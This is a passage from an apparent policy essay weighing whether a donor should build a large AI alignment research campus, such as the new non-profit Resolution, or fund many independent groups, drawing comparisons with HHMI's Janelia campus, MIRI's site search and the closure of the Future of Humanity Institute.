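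Small campuses do little harm. In this example, a single-agenda campus built with new money could have up to 4 units, twice as much as an ordinary group, without raising the index. However, the index counts every group as having a different agenda, so fifty groups that shared all their assumptions would also score 200. It also doesn't measure the quality of an agenda, and a large organisation with a promising idea may be worth some loss of variety.

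### What a campus could offer

Resolution's founders make the most developed case for putting many alignment researchers in one organisation, and most of it would apply to a campus. One reason they give is independence from AI companies, because they think an outside organisation can more easily say loudly that alignment is too hard, if that is what it finds. They also argue that safety research inside the companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. Reed (2026), who interviewed Geoffrey Irving for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes Resolution's alternative as a portfolio of neglected research bets.

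This resembles the Janelia founders' complaint about universities. A large organisation that worked differently from the companies could make the field more varied in the same way, depending on where the donor's money comes from. A campus owned by the OpenAI Foundation would be only as independent of OpenAI's managers as the foundation was, and bad news from its researchers could reduce the value of its own endowment.

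A campus can also support projects too big for a small group. Rubin and O'Shea found that Janelia's small laboratories could invent a tool but often couldn't develop it at scale. So they set up project teams with specialised staff, for example to map the fly brain's wiring. Resolution's founders see a similar gap in alignment, where they say no non-profit theory group has yet changed how companies build their largest models. They want engineers to work beside theorists and to automate as much of the research as possible.

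The founders also expect the different lines of research to help each other. One example is debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge answers that would otherwise be too hard to check. A mathematician may prove that honest argument is the best strategy in a debate, but the proof is useless if training never leads the systems to find that strategy. Someone who studies how neural networks learn might be able to tell whether it will. The founders worry that if separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months, they will have very few chances to combine their knowledge in this way before superintelligence arrives.

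The argument is plausible, though the route-finding experiment by Bernstein and colleagues suggests that people can get much of this benefit without constant contact. The argument also creates a problem for anyone who wants to build a campus, because a campus can take years to build. HHMI decided to build Janelia in 2001 and opened it in 2006. Donors who expect superintelligence in three years would do better to rent an office, and a purpose-built campus makes sense mainly for those who think there is time for slow projects.

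Computing and security are better reasons for scale. Resolution expects AI companies to withhold some of their best models from the public for long periods and share them only with organisations that have invested heavily in security. A campus could spread the cost of that security over hundreds of people, but a group of five couldn't afford it. The announcement also says that most of the expected benefit would come from using AI systems heavily in research, which is expensive. Resolution initially wanted $100–150 million and is preparing to raise at least ten times as much if the work goes well.

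But shared computing and security don't require a shared agenda. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* distinguishes centralising a field's infrastructure, as CERN does, from centralising its goals, as the Manhattan Project did. According to the essay, alignment research had neither, and many independent researchers could only afford to work on very small models. A donor could fix this by running a secure computing centre for groups it doesn't employ.

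There is also a case for concentrating people when a field is very young. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes a standalone institute for AI governance with about fourteen resident scholars and $12 million a year. Wallsten argues that the pool of talent is too thin to support several institutes instead of one. In his view, nuclear strategy came mainly from one institute, the RAND Corporation in California, and its ideas then spread. This is close to Kitcher's point about critical mass. The argument applies less well to alignment, which already has dozens of organisations. A fourteen-person institute would also be a much smaller risk than a campus of several hundred.

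### What it could cost the field

Resolution's founders acknowledge that a shortage of experienced researchers already makes it hard to start new organisations, and that they may add to the shortage by recruiting the same people. Their founding team comes from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn. The British team had run the £30 million Alignment Project, which supports many outside groups, so some of the people who were funding work across the field have left to start one large organisation.

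Resolution may not have caused this loss. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he was leaving the institute for family reasons and moving back to the Bay Area. If he would have left anyway, he was choosing between Resolution and another employer there, possibly an AI company. Measuring displacement accurately would require asking every recruit what they would otherwise have done.

Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders admit that this could harm early-career researchers, who would lose potential supervisors to an organisation that won't take them. Janelia did better in one respect by hiring a fifth of its group leaders straight from graduate training. Rubin and O'Shea say that such people rarely put themselves forward, so Janelia had to seek them out.

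The power of a few leaders is harder to judge in advance. Resolution plans to give a handful of research directors substantial control over their areas, including hiring, and they will all report to Irving. If he lets them disagree with him, the index is like that of the five-director case in the table, 225, but it is closer to 651 if he overrules them. The announcement lists five areas of interest, two of which are the specialities of Irving and his co-founder Daniel Murfet. But it also lists agent foundations, and Good Ventures reportedly considered most work in that area below its bar for funding. An organisation with its own leaders can therefore spend a donor's money on something the donor wouldn't have chosen, which is less likely on a campus that the donor runs.

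Suddenly closing a research programme would be worse in alignment than in biology. Researchers in Janelia's rodent laboratories can apply to hundreds of universities that do similar work. If an alignment campus closed a programme that employed most of the specialists in some approach, few non-profits could take them all, and AI companies would probably hire many of them. Those researchers might then work on different questions, and they would need a company's permission to publish.

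A university wouldn't necessarily protect them either. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. In Wallsten's account, the institute had outside funding and a higher profile than its department, and it didn't fit a system designed to manage professors and degrees. He says neither poor work nor a lack of money caused the closure. So a donor who wants to guard against closure has to consider the host as well as the funder.

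### Where biology is a poor guide

HHMI could choose between a campus and 60 more investigators because universities already had plenty of excellent laboratories that it didn't fund. An alignment donor can't add 60 established groups because they don't exist. Many of the people who might lead new ones would have to leave another alignment group or an AI company. Grants would therefore also draw some people away from existing teams, and a fair comparison with a campus has to count them.

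Alignment researchers also have less need for a special building. Biologists need animals and microscopes in the same place, while Resolution can employ people in Melbourne. This weakens the case for a campus, but it also makes a mistake easier to reverse. If the donor rents offices and computing power, it can split the campus into separate organisations without having to move laboratories.

Automation makes the comparison even less reliable. If AI systems come to do most of the research, an organisation with eighty people and a billion dollars of computing could produce more than the rest of the field combined, and counts of researchers would badly understate its influence. Separate groups might also be less independent than they look. If they all use the same two or three commercial models to suggest experiments and check proofs, they may overlook the same ideas and miss the same errors.

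### Choices that would reduce the harm

The most obvious precaution is to choose a site near universities. *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* describes how MIRI, then mainly a research organisation, looked instead in 2021 for a quiet property of at least 20 acres, close to nature, where people could think clearly. After hundreds of hours it had two favourites, outside Bellingham in Washington State and Peekskill in New York. A commenter who worked for Open Philanthropy, but was speaking personally, warned that the distance from big cities would make it hard to hire people, especially those whose partners also needed jobs.

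MIRI stayed in Berkeley because it had become unsure of its strategy and didn't want to pay for a move based on a guess about its work in two or five years. It also decided that Bellingham was too isolated, and worried about Lyme disease near Peekskill. This caution looks wise now, since MIRI would have owned a forest retreat designed for research, which it mostly gave up for policy work in 2024.

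The main cost of a city site is rent. Homes in Bellingham cost about 40% as much per square foot as homes in Berkeley when MIRI was looking. Some evidence, mostly argument and anecdote, suggests that being in a city makes hiring easier, but Janelia filled its posts outside a city. The evidence that being near a university improves research is weaker still, because Catalini studied moves within one campus and Waldinger found little effect from losing nearby colleagues.

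Berkeley is a university city where much of the alignment community already lives. A campus there could hire easily, but its staff would mostly meet people they already knew. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, already has a fitted-out campus in downtown Berkeley, and suggested in *Express interest in an "FHI of the West"* that it could support a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute. A donor who wants outside criticism might do better in a university city with few alignment researchers, though hiring would be somewhat harder. Wallsten would keep his institute away from Washington and Brussels for a similar reason, so that its scholars don't become part of the political world they study.

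Doctoral partnerships would address the shortage of supervisors if the campus took enough students to make up for those its staff would have taught elsewhere. The money matters less than the supervisors' time and the delay, since a student who starts in 2027 may not finish until 2032 or 2033. Waldinger's finding that good local professors mattered a great deal to doctoral students is fairly strong evidence that the students would benefit. The evidence that these students would protect the campus from monoculture is weak, since most students in Quebec worked on projects that their supervisors had helped to define. A partnership would protect against monoculture better if each student also had a university supervisor who was free to disagree with the campus.

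An open competition for research areas would bring in ideas that the leadership hadn't thought of, but it is slow. HHMI planned its competition for 2019 and 2020 and launched the next research area in 2022, while Coefficient Giving took six weeks from its first conversation with Resolution to confirm the grant. Many alignment researchers would consider a delay of two or three years unacceptable. A three-month competition would avoid most of the delay, but it would favour people who already had a proposal ready. The evidence is thin. Experiments on groupthink suggest that groups with clear procedures decide somewhat better, and Janelia's policy of open competition apparently didn't bind HHMI in 2026.

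Outside reviewers are inexpensive, but suitable ones are hard to find. In a small field, a reviewer may be a friend, a competitor or someone who hopes for a grant from the same donor. Wallsten wants reviewers who have no stake in the institute's survival or in winning the next review contract. He also suggests that the founders redesign or abandon the institute if its research hasn't informed a single policy or company decision in five years. An alignment campus could use a similar test, though perhaps with a longer deadline for research on systems that don't exist yet.

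It would help to have different people review a campus's results and its choice of research. Even if Rubin was right that outside committees are too conservative to choose research, they can still check whether a result is correct. Danchev and colleagues' findings on centralised communities moderately support paying independent teams to repeat a campus's most important experiments, although their data were about genes. There is hardly any direct evidence that review boards make institutes choose better problems.

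A fund for dissenting work would pay people whose approach the leadership considers wrong. If the campus in the example gave a fifth of its 30 units to three groups with independent agendas, the index would fall from 651 to 466. However, if the leadership has good judgement, most of this money will go to worse projects. The evidence for such a fund comes almost entirely from models. In the worked example of a method dropped too early, making one group in ten independent roughly halved the chance that everyone would abandon a good method. No institute has tested whether this happens in practice.

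If a campus funds dissenters, someone other than its leaders would have to choose them, because the leaders would tend to pick those they find most reasonable. Resolution has a small budget for grants to outside researchers, which could support some people who disagree with it. But Resolution's own staff will choose the recipients, and it also intends to use the budget for shared services the whole community needs.

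Exit funding would make a closure less harmful to the people affected. Under Janelia's 2019 terms, a senior group leader who had to leave without further HHMI support got roughly three years' budget. Rubin and O'Shea also valued letting the best scientists leave as HHMI investigators, because HHMI could then close a research area without implying that its scientists were bad. Janelia offered junior group leaders $1.5 million, and paying that to fifteen groups would cost $22.5 million, about a sixth of its annual budget. Such money gives people time to find another job. It won't be known whether it also lets a line of research continue until Janelia's rodent laboratories have settled elsewhere, and it may make a campus's leaders more willing to close research areas.

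A donor could give the campus an irrevocable endowment, as Wallsten recommends. He cites the $280 million irrevocable trust that pays for the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions by Meta. If a campus spent 4–5% of its endowment each year, a budget like Janelia's would require around $3 billion. The endowment would protect researchers from a donor who lost interest, but not from their own director. It would also make a failing campus hard to close, though Wallsten wants his institute to be easy to wind down if it stops being useful.

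The remaining option is to give grants to many groups and build no campus. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made awards of £50,000 to £1 million through the Alignment Project, which also offers computing and expert advice. At the maximum award, £30 million would pay for thirty groups. This option has the best evidence of those considered here, since HHMI's investigators did very well with long-term grants at universities, and Danchev's results favour independent teams. But HHMI picked investigators who were already outstanding, and AISI's grants are much smaller than HHMI's.

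The main drawback of funding many groups is the work of choosing and supporting them. Coefficient Giving could have made roughly a hundred awards of AISI's largest size with the money it gave Resolution, but it has very few people to assess them. Each group would also need its own computing and security, unless the donor paid for a shared centre.

A donor could fund a few large teams instead of one campus or a hundred small grants. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes very large grants to single teams, rising to as much as $1 billion if the results remain good. Any organisation with a promising plan and enough technical skill could apply. In the example, three independent teams with 10 units each would give an index of 296, less than half that of a single campus with the same money. A donor might find suitable teams outside the usual circles. *Institute for Responsible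 Superintelligence (RESI)* describes another new non-profit, whose founders come from cryptography and other fields and want to design AI systems whose safety people can analyse before release. Their goal overlaps with Resolution's, but they learned to think about security elsewhere. Three teams would duplicate some engineering and compete for the same few experienced people, so the donor would have to accept the extra cost.
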